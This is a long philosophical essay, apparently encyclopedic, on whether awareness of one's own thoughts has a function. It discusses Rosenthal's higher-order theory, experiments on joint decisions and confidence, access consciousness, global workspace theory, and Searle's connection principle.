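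Shea, Boldt and colleagues (2014) make a more specific proposal in *Supra-personal cognitive control and metacognition*. They begin with monitoring that needs no awareness. For example, a group of neurons may represent the length of a line by their average firing rate. If their rates differ widely, the estimate is less reliable, and the brain can give it less weight. Shea and colleagues then ask why humans also have a kind of monitoring that they can report.

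Shea and colleagues argue that automatic metacognition works only within one person. My brain can learn to use signs of its own uncertainty, but it has no access to the signs in yours. If two people are hunting a rabbit, it helps if one can tell the other that he can see it clearly. Shea and colleagues suggest that reportable confidence evolved for this purpose, and that people began using it to control their own thinking only later, as a side effect. Reporting also lets people teach one another how to think. For example, someone who runs out of animals to name can learn from others to try farm animals, then pets.

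They also offer a weaker version, that reportable confidence has this use today, whatever it evolved for. They decline to speculate about how any of this relates to the origin of consciousness. A later paper, *Knowing Ourselves Together*, says that this kind of monitoring serves both the individual and the group. The benefits it lists for the individual include recognising errors and noticing lapses of attention.

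The main evidence comes from experiments on joint decisions. In *Optimally interacting minds*, Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues (2010) showed pairs of people two displays of six striped patches, each for 85 milliseconds. In one display, one patch had slightly more contrast than the rest. Each person privately said whether that patch was in the first or second display. If they disagreed, they talked it over and gave a joint answer. In the first experiment, with 15 pairs, the joint answers were significantly more sensitive to small differences in contrast than the better member's own answers.

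Bahrami and colleagues explain this by supposing that the two people tell each other how confident they are and give more weight to the more confident one. If their individual sensitivities are *s*₁ and *s*₂, the best they can do together is

*s*<sub>pair</sub> = (*s*₁ + *s*₂) / √2.

Two people with a sensitivity of 1 would reach 1.41 together. If their sensitivities were 1 and 0.3, the pair would reach only 0.92, so the better member should ignore the worse one. The pair gains nothing once the weaker member's sensitivity falls below about 41 percent of the stronger member's.

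According to *What failure in collective decision-making tells us about metacognition* (Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues, 2012), the reason is that confidence depends on both how large a difference looks and how clearly the person sees it. Someone may be confident because they saw a small difference clearly or because they had a poor view of what looked like a large one. Their partner hears only that they are confident, so can't allow for the poor view.

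Three further experiments from 2010 tested the explanation. In the first, the researchers secretly made the displays harder to see for one member of each pair, and the pairs no longer did reliably better than their better member. In the second, 14 pairs could exchange only their choices. They did no better than their better member, even though they learned the right answer after every trial and so knew each other's past record. In the third, 11 pairs could talk, and they did benefit, even though they never learned who had been right.

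Talking isn't essential, however. Koriat (2012), in *When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?*, had 38 people do the same task alone and say how confident they were in each answer. He then paired their results and took the more confident person's answer each time. These answers were right 69.9 percent of the time, compared with 67.8 percent for the better member of each pair. Taking the most confident answer from groups of three raised the figure to 71.9 percent. *Does interaction matter?* reports that this rule does as well as real discussion when the partners are about equally reliable, and worse when they are not.

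The rule fails badly on questions that most people get wrong. When Koriat used lines and shapes that misled most participants, the more confident answers were right only 19.9 percent of the time, compared with 26.6 percent for the better member of each pair of participants. If two people disagree about whether the capital of Australia is Canberra or Sydney, the more confident one is probably wrong. Koriat concludes that confidence follows what most people would answer, which is usually but not always right. This gives some support to Rosenthal's claim that awareness has varied effects. But people face many more questions on which the common answer is right, so awareness could still be clearly beneficial on average.

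These experiments mostly concern what people see. Blanchard, Aidman and colleagues (2026), in *How trait confidence and communication shape dyadic decision outcomes and confidence matching*, studied something closer to beliefs. They gave 105 pairs of students general-knowledge questions, such as whether "orthodox" means religious or conventional, and had them answer each one twice. Students who answered again on their own did not improve. Those who first saw their partner's answer and confidence improved by about 5 to 9 percentage points, depending on how confident the members of the pair generally were, and those who discussed the question improved by about 7 to 10 points.

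The scores were not very reliable, since each test had only ten usable questions. The larger problem is that the partners shared more than their confidence. A student who explains where she has come across the word "orthodox" also gives her partner information about the word. Even the students who didn't talk saw their partner's answer along with the confidence rating, and no group saw the answers alone, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from knowing how sure the other person was.

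People can also express confidence without mentioning themselves. For example, "It was definitely the second one" is a remark about the displays. They may not even need words. In *Haptic communication optimises joint decisions and affords implicit confidence sharing* (Pezzulo, Roche and Saint-Bauzel, 2021), pairs of participants did much the same visual task but could not see or hear each other. When they disagreed, they jointly moved a pair of linked handles left or right, and each could feel how hard the other was pushing. Pairs with similar sensitivities again did better than their better member. They took about 3 seconds to agree, compared with about 14 seconds in the earlier experiments with talking.

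The person whose choice prevailed had usually moved first and pushed harder, so force and timing apparently conveyed confidence. This counts against the idea that people have to *report* their confidence to share it. Pezzulo and colleagues didn't test whether participants were aware of how confident they were, and many of them probably were. A partner also couldn't have learned from a push on a handle that you were only confident because you always pick the second display. You would need words to explain that, and some knowledge of your own habits.

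### Whether it matters that awareness is quick

In a general reply to the social proposals, Rosenthal accepts that it is useful to be able to think of oneself as having certain thoughts and desires. But he argues that people can do this without those thoughts and desires being conscious, as when a patient learns of a desire from a psychiatrist. Someone who always had to infer their own thoughts from what they said and did could still explain themselves to others and tell them what to expect. The awareness that makes a thought conscious also seems immediate. Rosenthal grants that such awareness might occur "more rapidly and more often", but says that the immediacy adds no further function.

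The reply works well for the joint-decision experiments. The participants were in no hurry, and they had some evidence besides any immediate sense of how sure they were. People generally take longer to answer when they are less confident, so someone who noticed their own hesitation could infer that they were unsure. Shea and colleagues mention theories on which confidence is sometimes based on this kind of evidence.

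Inferring that your mind has wandered works less well in a moving car. Suppose Ben is driving his mother to the concert and keeps thinking about a row at work. If he is aware of this, he can tell her he is distracted and ask her to watch for the turning. If he had to infer it, as the man with the contract might from an unturned page, he would find out later or not at all, and they could miss the turning.

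Rosenthal could answer that the speed comes from the process by which Ben forms thoughts about his own mind, and that the seeming immediacy is only a sign that this process is quick, like the noise of the train. He may be right about the immediacy, but the question was whether it helps that Ben's thought about work is conscious. On Rosenthal's theory, that thought is conscious because Ben has a higher-order thought about it, and the higher-order thought leads him to speak to his mother in time. If it had come later or not at all, he would have lost the benefit.

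In his reply, Rosenthal also changes the comparison, which was between a conscious thought and the same thought when it is not conscious. He compares conscious thoughts only with unconscious thoughts that people have managed to infer. This makes the benefit of consciousness look smaller than it is, because most unconscious thoughts are ones nobody has inferred, and their owners can't report them.

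The value of this speed depends on how often a few seconds matter, which nobody seems to have measured. Researchers could ask some people to rate their confidence in each answer, and ask others to rate theirs by watching a recording of themselves answering. If partners used both sets of ratings equally well, even under time pressure, Rosenthal's reply would be much stronger.

### How thoughts could become conscious without being selected for it

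If awareness of thoughts brings so little benefit, it is puzzling that people have so much of it. Rosenthal suggests that it arose as a by-product of speech and of people's attempts to explain one another. His account, which draws on the philosopher Wilfrid Sellars, goes roughly as follows:

1. People can already speak. Their thoughts cause what they say, and their desires cause much of what they do, but they have no concept of a thought or a desire.
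2. Being curious, they wonder why people say and do things, and suppose that there are causes inside them. They tell remarks apart by their meaning, so they tell the inner causes of remarks apart in the same way. One cause goes with saying that the river is high, another with saying that it will rain. They now have the concept of a state with content.
3. They apply this theory to themselves as well. A woman hears herself say that the river is high and concludes that she thinks so. Her thought is not yet conscious, because she knows about it by consciously observing what she says, as she knows about her neighbours' thoughts.
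4. With practice, she draws such conclusions automatically, sometimes from observations she doesn't notice making. She now seems to know immediately what she thinks, and so her thought is conscious.
5. In the end she doesn't have to say anything. Being inclined to say that the river is high is enough to make her think that she thinks so.

The account doesn't require conscious thoughts to be more useful than unconscious ones. It does depend on the woman consciously hearing herself, but Rosenthal explains conscious perception separately and thinks that animals without language have it too.

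The last step also supports his claim that any thought a person puts into words is conscious. Being able to say "I think it's raining" as easily as "it's raining" doesn't guarantee that a speaker has the higher-order thought. But if the last step is right, and being inclined to speak automatically produces such a thought, then speakers will have it.

But the claim can't be true of all speakers, because the people in the first step have no concept of a thought and so talk without having any conscious thoughts. A two-year-old who says that the dog has gone may be in the same position. So Rosenthal should say that putting a thought into words makes it conscious only in people who have learned to ascribe thoughts to themselves and do so by habit. This would still explain why adults who do sums in words are aware of what they are thinking. But it makes the link between speech and awareness a learned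 habit, which may sometimes fail, as when someone blurts out a remark and is surprised to hear it.

Rosenthal has no direct evidence that any of this happened and offers it as a reasonable speculation. His account implies that animals without language have thoughts, but no conscious ones. The neuroscientist Chris Frith suggested to him that an animal might infer its own thoughts from its behavior, without speech. Rosenthal answers that this would require concepts that probably develop only with language. This seems hard to test, since the usual sign that a thought is conscious is that its owner can report it.

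The account is also more compatible with a function for awareness than it seems. Rosenthal agrees that a theory of other people's minds makes complex social life possible, and that people must already be very good at applying it to themselves before awareness becomes immediate. People tend to get that much practice at things worth doing. Even if immediate awareness began as a by-product, it may have become useful since. The biologists Stephen Jay Gould and Elisabeth Vrba, whom Rosenthal cites for the point that not every widespread trait is an adaptation, coined the term "exaptation" for traits that are useful in a way they did not evolve for.

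### Whether such costly thoughts would need a benefit

Rosenthal reports an objection from Carruthers to any account of this kind. If every conscious state needs a separate higher-order thought, the brain must produce an enormous number of them, and brain tissue uses a lot of energy. These thoughts would not have evolved unless they brought some powerful advantage. Carruthers therefore requires only a *disposition* to have them.

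Carruthers assumes that higher-order thoughts would roughly double the demands on the cortex, but Rosenthal replies that this is unclear. He adds that traits can spread without being useful, and sometimes even when they harm the organism. He also argues that a brain always ready to produce a higher-order thought may need nearly as much machinery as one that produces it.

The first point is the strongest, because the objection depends on how much of the brain's resources higher-order thoughts require, and Carruthers seems to have no measurement of this. The thought that one thinks it is raining might reuse much of what the brain already does in thinking that it is raining. The second point is weaker. A useless trait can persist if it requires few resources, but it is less likely to survive the more it requires, so Rosenthal can't rely on this point if higher-order thoughts turn out to require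 a lot.

He could say instead that if people gain a great deal from understanding one another, and can't become skilled at it without also forming many idle thoughts about themselves, selection could favour the skill despite the waste. Carruthers's objection would then succeed only if brains could easily have evolved to understand others without producing so many idle thoughts.

### Sharing the contents without needing the awareness

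Halligan and Oakley, the psychologists who think that awareness has no effects, also give communication a central role. In *Giving Up on Consciousness as the Ghost in the Machine* (2021), they propose that unconscious brain systems continually put together a "personal narrative" from selected perceptions, thoughts and actions. People experience this narrative, but the benefit comes from telling others what is in it, which lets a group build up a shared stock of knowledge and ideas.

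They therefore agree with Shea and colleagues that sharing what is in one's mind is useful, and with Rosenthal that this doesn't make awareness useful. When Ben tells his neighbour about his plan, they would say that the same brain activity produced both his awareness of the plan and his remark. Rosenthal can't say this about a remark that reports a thought, because on his theory the awareness is itself a thought, which the remark expresses.

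Halligan and Oakley argue that awareness depends entirely on the brain, and compare it to digestion, which is nothing more than the workings of the gut. But digestion feeds the body, so if awareness is a brain process in the same way, it can have effects too. To show that it has none, they would need evidence that Ben's brain would have produced the same remark without it. They point out, with examples from hypnosis and brain damage, that many people do things without being aware of the causes. Those cases mostly concern actions and mistaken beliefs about them, and don't include people who regularly give accurate reports of thoughts they are unaware of having.

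## Theories that define consciousness by its role in reasoning

To tell someone what you are thinking, you must be aware of the thought, and it must also be ready for use in speech. Some theorists define consciousness by this kind of readiness, or by the awareness of the world that a mental state provides, without requiring awareness of one's own mind. If they are right, a thought does more when it is conscious almost by definition.

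### Ready for use

Block calls a state access conscious if having it makes its content ready for use as a premise in reasoning, in the rational control of action and in the rational control of speech. Meeting all three conditions is enough, but he doesn't require the one about speech, because he wants to allow that chimpanzees have such states. His standard examples are thoughts, beliefs and desires. The same thought can be access conscious at one time and not at another, just as his car is accessible to him at some times but not when his wife has it.

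Anna's thought about the rain led her to plan a trip to the paint shop, so it played a part in at least one piece of reasoning. Whether it was access conscious depends on what else it could have led to. Block could count it as conscious if it would also have led her to say "it's pouring" had her sister asked about the weather, and to shut a window had she left one open. Rosenthal still would not, because Anna was unaware of having the thought. If the thought could have led only to the plan, Block would probably not count it as conscious either.

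Rosenthal's argument from content therefore fails if "conscious" means access conscious. He could still say that a thought has its content whether or not it is conscious, but he couldn't conclude that its rational connections tend to hold either way, because a thought that is not access conscious lacks many of them by definition.

The definition also limits what access consciousness can explain. In *In Praise of Poise*, Stoljar points out that by "poised" for a use, Block means disposed towards it in a certain way. So saying that Anna drew on her thought because it was access conscious is like saying that a glass broke because it was fragile. That may be true, and it rules out that the glass was sturdy and someone hit it with a hammer, but it doesn't explain what made the glass fragile.

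### Broadcasting a thought

The psychologist Bernard Baars proposed global workspace theory, and the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene and others developed it into a theory of the brain. According to the theory, the mind contains many specialised systems that do much of their work separately. Information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it to many of these systems at once, so that memory, speech and planning can all use it.

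According to Newen and Montemayor, Dehaene thinks consciousness lets people keep information for as long as they need it, compress it, and pass the result on for further processing. To multiply 13 by 14 in your head, you might work out that ten fourteens are 140 and keep 140 in mind while you work out that three fourteens are 42. Compression would help Ben, who can reduce five steps about buses and trains to "we'll be there by 7:30" and use that to decide when to eat.

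A workspace theorist can accept that some rational thinking happens without consciousness, because a thought that stays within one system can still lead to other thoughts in that system. The thought gains further rational connections only when the brain broadcasts it, so Rosenthal's argument from content doesn't apply to this view.

Rosenthal could say that broadcasting helps people reason and that their awareness of their thoughts merely accompanies it. Carruthers, in *Why the question of animal consciousness might not matter very much*, makes a similar point about felt experience. He accepts that people's conscious experiences are widely available to other systems, but denies that they are available *because* they are conscious. On his view, the brains of animals that can't think about their own minds might broadcast perceptions almost as widely, but these perceptions would not be conscious.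 A workspace theorist would reject this distinction between being widely broadcast and being conscious.

The theory is also vague about what sort of workspace makes for consciousness. Shepherd and Bayne observe, in *How to think about the functions of consciousness*, that nobody has yet specified this precisely enough for us to apply it to infants or other animals. They agree, however, that if some version of the theory is true, the functions of consciousness must involve combining information and controlling behaviour flexibly.

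### Awareness of the world

Dretske defines a conscious state as one that makes you aware of something, so on his view conscious states are obviously useful. If thinking about the rain is one way of being aware of it, then Anna's thought was conscious all along, even though she was unaware of having it. Rosenthal's examples of unconscious thinking would then be examples of conscious thinking that people don't notice, and he would have nothing to compare conscious thinking with.

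This extension to thoughts is not entirely natural, since it is odd to say that someone is aware of next year's holiday just because they are thinking about it. The main objection is still that the view counts subliminal perception as conscious. Carruthers adds that healthy people may have two visual systems, one that guides the details of their movements and another that supplies their beliefs and plans. Both represent the world, but only the second seems to produce conscious experiences.

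Dretske later replied that a perception is conscious only if the person can cite it as a reason for doing something. Rosenthal answers that to cite a perception you must have a thought about it, so Dretske has reintroduced higher-order awareness. This doesn't quite follow, because being *able* to cite a perception requires only that you could have such a thought. Dretske could also have required only that the person be able to cite the fact she perceives. A driver who explains that she went because the light was green is citing a fact about the light, and doesn't have to mention seeing it. But a state that provides reasons in this way is very close to an access-conscious state, so the revised view would give consciousness its function for much the same reason as Block's definition does.

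### Whether the dispute is about a word

We can test whether people disagree only about the word "conscious" by avoiding it. We could instead call a thought *available* if it is ready for many uses, and *noticed* if the person is aware of having it in the immediate way that Rosenthal describes.

Much of the disagreement then disappears. Rosenthal has no reason to deny that available thoughts are more useful than unavailable ones. Block treats awareness of one's own states as a different thing that people also call consciousness, so he can accept that noticing a thought adds little. They may still disagree about which property people usually mean by "conscious", but settling that wouldn't show whether noticing a thought helps.

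The remaining question is whether a thought's availability leads people to notice it, or the reverse. Perhaps a thought becomes available and people then tend to notice it. Rosenthal suggests something like this for perception, where he thinks flexible thinking about what one sees very likely brings higher-order thoughts with it. The benefit would then come from the flexible thinking. But noticing a thought might also make it more available. If Ben notices that he has been taking the 5:10 for granted, he may mention it to his neighbour, who knows the Sunday timetable. Both could happen on different occasions, and choosing a definition won't settle how often either does.

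Block would still disagree with Cohen and Dennett about felt experience if they all gave up the word "consciousness", because he allows for experiences that the person has no way of using or reporting. In *Consciousness, accessibility, and the mesh between psychology and neuroscience*, he wants to separate the brain processes behind experience from those that let people report it. He suggests identifying the first kind in cases where people are confident about what they experience, and then looking for it in parts of the mind that they can't report on. Cohen and Dennett reject such a separation in *Consciousness cannot be separated from function*.

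Shepherd and Bayne recommend looking for the functions of consciousness by starting from a particular capacity, such as detecting errors, and asking whether some aspect of consciousness makes it possible, improves it or gets in its way. They think it is a mistake to start from a theory of what consciousness is, since the theories are too disputed and too incomplete. They also warn that conscious moods, perceptions and thoughts may do very different things. If so, a function discovered for conscious vision might not apply to conscious thoughts.

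Shepherd and Bayne also question Rosenthal's method of comparing conscious states with unconscious states of the same type. They say that it may sometimes be more useful to compare a creature in a conscious state with one that lacks the state altogether. That could show what the whole state contributes, but it wouldn't isolate the contribution of awareness, because someone who never thought about the rain lacks both the thought and the awareness of it.

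### Available but unnoticed

If a thought were widely available while the person was unaware of having it, Block and the workspace theorists would count it as conscious, but Rosenthal would not. If it still did everything that an available thought normally does, that would support Rosenthal's claim that noticing a thought adds little.

Young children may provide examples. Newen and Montemayor say that children fully understand their own beliefs, as opposed to other people's, only when they can pass the explicit false-belief test at about four. In this test, a child has to say what somebody with a mistaken belief will think or do. A three-year-old who thinks the dog is in the garden can look for it there, tell her father where it is and work out that the gate should be shut. If she can't yet think of herself as believing things, her thought is available in all the ways Block requires, but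 she has no higher-order thought about it.

This is some of the best evidence that thoughts can be available but unnoticed, because it concerns beliefs and not just perceptions. But a child who fails the test may still have a simpler idea of thinking, which might be enough for her to notice her thoughts. Comparing her with an older child also can't show what noticing adds, because older children differ in many other ways.

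Research on animals faces a similar difficulty. Newen and Montemayor describe an experiment on rhesus monkeys. The monkeys saw a picture and, after a delay, had to pick it out from four. A correct choice earned a large food reward and a wrong one earned nothing, but the monkeys could instead press a button for a small reward. They pressed the button more often after long delays. Newen and Montemayor conclude that the monkeys had some awareness of how well they remembered.

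Carruthers offers another explanation of similar experiments, in which monkeys and dolphins could skip difficult judgements about patterns or tones. An animal may believe something only weakly, and so be equally inclined towards two responses. This conflict makes it anxious, and it tends to look for more information, as the dolphins did by moving their heads from side to side. If that doesn't help, a simple rule to take a third option when in that state would lead the animal to skip the judgement. The animal would have to detect the state but would not have to think of it as uncertainty.

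If Carruthers is right, these animals adapt their behaviour sensibly without noticing their own thoughts. But his explanation shows only that they *could* do this. It also suggests why the test is so hard to apply to creatures that can't speak, since researchers have to judge both availability and noticing from the same behaviour.

In blindsight, the flexible use of information and the experience of it seem to be lost together, though this evidence concerns perception only. Persaud and Cowey asked a patient known as GY to name the *opposite* of a pattern's position, so that he should say "down" if it was in the upper part of his visual field. He did this easily on his sighted side. On his blind side he tended to name the real position, and did so more as the contrast of the pattern increased. So he couldn't use the information flexibly, and he reported no experience of the pattern. This doesn't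 show whether flexible use required him to be aware of seeing the pattern or only required the information to reach the right systems.

Experiments on monkeys with similar brain damage are even harder to interpret. Cowey and Stoerig trained a monkey to press a button when no light appeared. When they showed a light on its blind side, it pressed the button, although other tests indicated that it could discriminate such lights. Many people have taken this to mean that the monkey was reporting that it was unaware of the light. But Carruthers points out that the monkey may have been indicating only that there was no light. A person's answer can be ambiguous in the same way, but we can ask a person what they meant.

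Rosenthal expects adults who can speak to have few thoughts that are available but unnoticed, because he thinks that just being inclined to express a thought makes them aware of it. To find one, researchers would therefore need to observe people using a thought in several ways while absorbed in something else, without asking a question that makes them notice it.

### Noticed but unavailable

The reverse case would be a thought that someone is aware of but can't use. A word on the tip of the tongue doesn't fit, because the person is aware of knowing a word but not of which word it is. To notice the thought that it is raining, you have to represent it as a thought about rain. That may be enough to make "it is raining" available to you, even if the original thought influences nothing else.

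Block mentions a problem of this form, which he credits to the philosopher Paul Horwich. An unavailable state might cause a second state that has the same content and is available. Block doesn't want the first state to count as access conscious merely because it caused the second. He admits that he would need a more precise account of what it means for a content to be available "in virtue of" a particular state, and he doesn't try to give one. If causing an available state isn't enough, a person could notice a thought that wasn't itself available, while its content reached their reasoning through the higher-order thought.

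Such a case would be hard to recognise from outside, since the person would talk and act as if the original thought were available. Rosenthal also holds that people can report their conscious thoughts unless something else prevents them. People can therefore usually at least talk about a thought they have noticed, through their thought about it. This gives noticing a modest role, because it could let people use a thought that would otherwise have had little influence. The evidence from blindsight and animal memory doesn't show how often that happens.

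### Telling what is real from what is imagined

Unlike Rosenthal, Lau gives the higher-order mechanism in his theory a function, which he calls perceptual reality monitoring. The mechanism has to distinguish perception from imagination as well as from noise. When Ben looks at a queue outside the concert hall, his sensory areas respond to it, but they may also become active when he imagines one. If the mechanism classifies the activity as reflecting what is in front of him now, he consciously experiences the queue. The benefit is that he believes what he sees and doesn't act on what he only imagines.

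Newen and Montemayor object that if reality monitoring means only registering information that a creature is ready to act on, blindsight shows that it doesn't require experience. They accept that reality monitoring in a more demanding sense, which involves attention, could be a function of consciousness. Their objection is fair if Lau has to show that consciousness is necessary for reality monitoring. But he could claim only that conscious vision is a more reliable source of beliefs than unconscious vision, which may be true even though unconscious vision can guide some actions.

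People also have to distinguish what they believe from what they only suppose. Ben may suppose, while planning, that the 5:10 is running, but he should not set off for it just because he has supposed so. Supposing and believing already have different effects, much as wanting rain and expecting rain do, and Rosenthal can say that those effects distinguish the two. In Lau's theory, which is about perception, higher-order awareness monitors perceptions. A similar monitor for thoughts would be useful only if people often confused what they supposed with what they believed.

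Stephen Fleming and Matthias Michel have recently used reality monitoring to explain why conscious vision evolved. They argue that conscious vision is too slow to help with immediate reactions, because how people see a stimulus can change in response to something that appears more than a third of a second after it. Fish often detect a predator only when it is a body length or two away, and have to react at once. Animals on land can see about a hundred times as far, so they have time to plan. Planning requires them to keep what they see separate from the possibilities they are considering, and to decide when they have looked for long enough. Fleming and Michel think that consciousness arose with a mechanism that does both.

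Their proposal bears on the question about thoughts mainly because it suggests that the planning itself may be mostly unconscious. An animal's brain can run through a possible route in less than a fifth of a second, and they doubt that the animal experiences these simulations. If that is true of people as well, conscious vision provides a stable picture of the world, and unconscious processes use it to do much of the planning. Rosenthal could accept this without giving awareness of plans any function.

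Herzog and Doerig reply in *Silver bullets and sensory horizons* that all these functions could be performed without consciousness, so consciousness might be epiphenomenal. But consciousness can help with a function without being necessary for it. Shepherd and Bayne add that it could also be necessary without explaining much. A car can't reach 180 miles an hour if its starter is broken, but its speed depends much more on its engine and shape.

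### Choosing a tomato

Carruthers comes to nearly the opposite conclusion from Lau. He too explains felt experience by higher-order thought, but argues that such experience may be "almost epiphenomenal" in people. His main example is a shopper who picks a tomato because it is a luscious red. A monkey might pick a fruit for the same reason. Both see that the fruit is red, believe that red fruit is ripe and want ripe fruit, which explains both choices. If only the shopper's experience is conscious, that difference plays no part in the explanation.

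This is much like Rosenthal's argument about thoughts, but with the content of a perception in place of the content of a belief. Carruthers also needs a similar assumption, that the shopper would have made the same choice if her perception had not been available to higher-order thought. He concedes that there is no evidence for this apart from the theories he is defending. The monkey shows that a creature can choose well without such thoughts, but the shopper might still choose better with them, for instance by realising that the tomatoes only look so red because of the shop's lighting.

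Carruthers allows for exceptions of this kind. He says conscious experience matters when people think or talk about their experiences, or distinguish how things seem from how they are. He also discusses a patient who had surgery to disconnect the hemispheres of his brain. Researchers showed the word "Walk!" only to his right hemisphere, and he got up. When they asked why, he said he wanted a drink from the fridge. Carruthers would bet that the man then went and got one, because people like to act consistently with their own explanations. This is a guess about the patient, but it shows that Carruthers accepts that people's false thoughts about themselves can affect what they do.

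He argues against a larger function partly because people reason badly about reasoning. Without training, they are poor at spotting faulty arguments, and they learn most of their standards, including those of scientific method, from other people. If evolution had equipped them to monitor and repair their own thinking, they should be able to spot bad arguments well without being taught. But they are very good at understanding one another, which fits his view that higher-order thought evolved for that purpose.

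That is a reasonable argument about evolution, but it doesn't make self-monitoring useless now. A scientist can benefit from being taught to ask whether she believes a result only because she hoped for it, even if the practice is a few centuries old.

### Three kinds of consciousness

Newen and Montemayor give awareness of one's own thoughts a large role. In their ALARM theory, they distinguish three forms of consciousness. The first, basic arousal, includes pain and hunger. A person who touches a hot stove pulls her hand away before she feels anything, but the pain that follows makes her rest the hand and avoid other things that hurt. The second, general alertness, is ordinary attentive consciousness, which lets people pick out one feature of a situation and learn from it. Both are felt experience, and neither requires awareness of one's thoughts.

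The third form, reflexive consciousness, is awareness of your own or someone else's beliefs, desires and emotions, as when you think that you want to go to Hamburg next weekend. In the 2025 paper, Newen and Montemayor say that it lets people plan for the distant future, taking into account what they and others want. They also claim that you have to be aware of a strong desire as your own to restrain it or weigh it against others, and that having the desire consciously is not enough.

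If this were true, Rosenthal would be wrong about something important. But their evidence, which includes mirror self-recognition tests and the experiment on monkeys' memory, is mainly about which creatures have reflexive consciousness and when children develop it. These studies don't compare people with the same desires who differ only in whether they are aware of them. Desires can also restrain one another without help from reflexive consciousness, as when someone doesn't drink a second glass of wine because her desire to drive home is stronger.

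Some of the benefits Newen and Montemayor describe also come from understanding other people. In one of their examples, a person keeps holding a painfully hot plate so that others will admire her. To do this she has to think about what the others will think of her, which is different from being aware of her own desire for admiration. Because they treat awareness of oneself and of others together, it is hard to tell how much of the benefit they would attribute to self-awareness alone.

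Their third form of consciousness also requires more than Rosenthal does for a desire to be conscious. They describe attending to the desire and thinking about it, whereas in his theory a higher-order thought is usually unnoticed. Someone who deliberately considers whether she really wants to go to Hamburg has a *conscious* thought about her desire. So an experiment could show that people plan better when they stop to think about what they want, without showing whether the unnoticed awareness that accompanies their everyday thinking helps them.

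## Whether thought and understanding depend on consciousness

Rosenthal says that Anna's thought about the rain had its content and led to her plan even though she was unaware of having it. Some philosophers doubt that a state can be about anything unless consciousness is involved somewhere. If they are right, he can't attribute a thought's effects entirely to its content and conclude that consciousness contributes nothing, because the content would itself depend on consciousness.

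People who say that thought depends on consciousness may mean at least four different things:

1. Every thought is conscious.
2. Every thought could become conscious.
3. Thoughts have content only because of conscious experience.
4. Understanding something includes consciously grasping it.

One can accept some of these claims and reject others. For example, someone who thinks that unconscious thoughts derive their content from experiences must deny that every thought is conscious. "Conscious" can also mean different things in different claims. The claim that every thought is conscious may mean that people are aware of all their thoughts, while the claim that content comes from conscious experience is about what it is like to see, feel or think something.

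Most of these claims could still be true if Rosenthal is right that being aware of a thought brings little benefit. Every thought might be conscious even if its being conscious does nothing. The cook who solves a problem over the onions is a reason to think that some thoughts are unconscious, but that reason doesn't depend on how useful awareness is. A thought that could become conscious may work equally well if it never does. Thoughts might also get their content from experience even if awareness of them adds nothing to that content, just as a banknote gets its value from the central bank behind it whether or not its owner knows he has it.

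The claim about understanding is more open to challenge from evidence that consciousness has no function. Anyone who says that people explain and predict things better because they consciously grasp them is saying that consciousness has a function, so such evidence would count against their view. It would not count against someone who says only that conscious grasping is part of what "understanding" means.

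### What the argument from content takes for granted

Rosenthal's argument from content relies on unconscious thoughts having content. A philosopher who denies that unconscious states have content of their own will say that Rosenthal has assumed this by calling them thoughts. On this view, what happened in Anna's brain while she was on the phone led to her plan to go to the paint shop, but it was not about rain, or was about rain only in a derivative sense.

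Rosenthal could point out that the state in Anna's brain had just the effects that a thought about rain should have. His opponent can agree but deny that this makes it a thought about rain, since a thermostat behaves as if it wanted the room to be warm and few people conclude that it has desires. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because Anna's brain is far more flexible than a thermostat. But the two sides disagree about whether flexible behaviour is enough for content, and the argument from content doesn't settle that question.

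The argument therefore works only against people who already accept that unconscious thoughts have content. Many people who think awareness improves reasoning accept this, so the limitation isn't a serious weakness in an argument about function. But Rosenthal can't use the argument to prove that thought is possible without consciousness.

### Searle's connection principle

The best-known argument that unconscious thoughts depend on conscious ones is in Searle's *Consciousness, explanatory inversion, and cognitive science* (1990). He argues for a "connection principle", that an unconscious state can really be about something only if it is accessible in principle to consciousness. He used it to criticise researchers who explain behaviour by rules that nobody could ever become aware of following, such as some rules of grammar. In his view, the mind contains no such rules, only brain processes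 that produce regular behaviour.

The argument relies on what Searle calls aspectual shape. People always think of a thing *as* this or that, never in every respect at once. Ben can think of the same train as the 5:10 or as his train home from work. If he had thought of it as his train home from work, he might have realised that it was no use to him on a Sunday.

Ludwig (1993), in *A Dilemma for Searle's Argument for the Connection Principle*, reconstructs the argument roughly like this:

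1. Every state that is about something has an aspectual shape.
2. Facts about behaviour and neurons do not constitute aspectual shape.
3. While a mental state is unconscious, there is nothing to it except what the neurons are doing.
4. Unconscious mental states do have aspectual shapes, so they must get them from their relation to something else.
5. The only thing that could supply them is a conscious thought or experience that the state could become.
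6. So every unconscious mental state is one that could be conscious.

Anyone who thinks that a thought's causes and effects fix its content will reject the second step. The difference between thinking of a train as the 5:10 and thinking of it as the train home from work may be only that the first tends to lead to thoughts about clocks and timetables, and the second to thoughts about weekdays. Ludwig also worries that the fifth step may just reflect a failure to imagine any other source of aspectual shape. Searle himself called the argument "explanatory though not demonstrative".

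Ludwig mainly objects to Searle's claim that neurons can't supply aspectual shape by themselves. The claim may mean only that no description of Anna's neurons logically entails that she is thinking of the rain as rain. But her neurons might still *cause* a thought with that shape, and then there would be no need to bring in a possible conscious thought. Or the claim may mean that neurons can't cause aspectual shape at all. Then conscious thoughts couldn't have it either, although Searle says that facts about neurons are always causally sufficient for mental facts. He could say that neurons cause it only in conscious thoughts, but that is what he has to prove.

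Ludwig still thinks the principle is true. He suggests that a better argument would start by asking what makes an unconscious state belong to one person rather than another, but he doesn't give that argument.

Fodor and Lepore, in *What Is The Connection Principle?*, ask what Searle means by saying that an unconscious state *could* be conscious. If he means only that somebody could consciously think a thought with the same content, anyone can accept the claim. Linguists, for example, consciously think about rules of grammar that, according to their theories, every speaker follows unconsciously. To challenge those theories, Searle has to say that the unconscious state itself could have been conscious.

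Fodor and Lepore doubt this, because a mental state's kind depends partly on what the state does. When a word is on the tip of your tongue, you tend to guess words with the right first letter and number of syllables. Once the word comes to you, you can say it. They suggest that such differences may be large enough that the unconscious and conscious states are two separate states, much as some whispers could not have been shouts.

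Rosenthal can't easily use this objection, since it requires that whatever makes a state conscious can also greatly change what the state does. He would probably say that the change comes from the word becoming more active in the brain, and that the awareness is a by-product.

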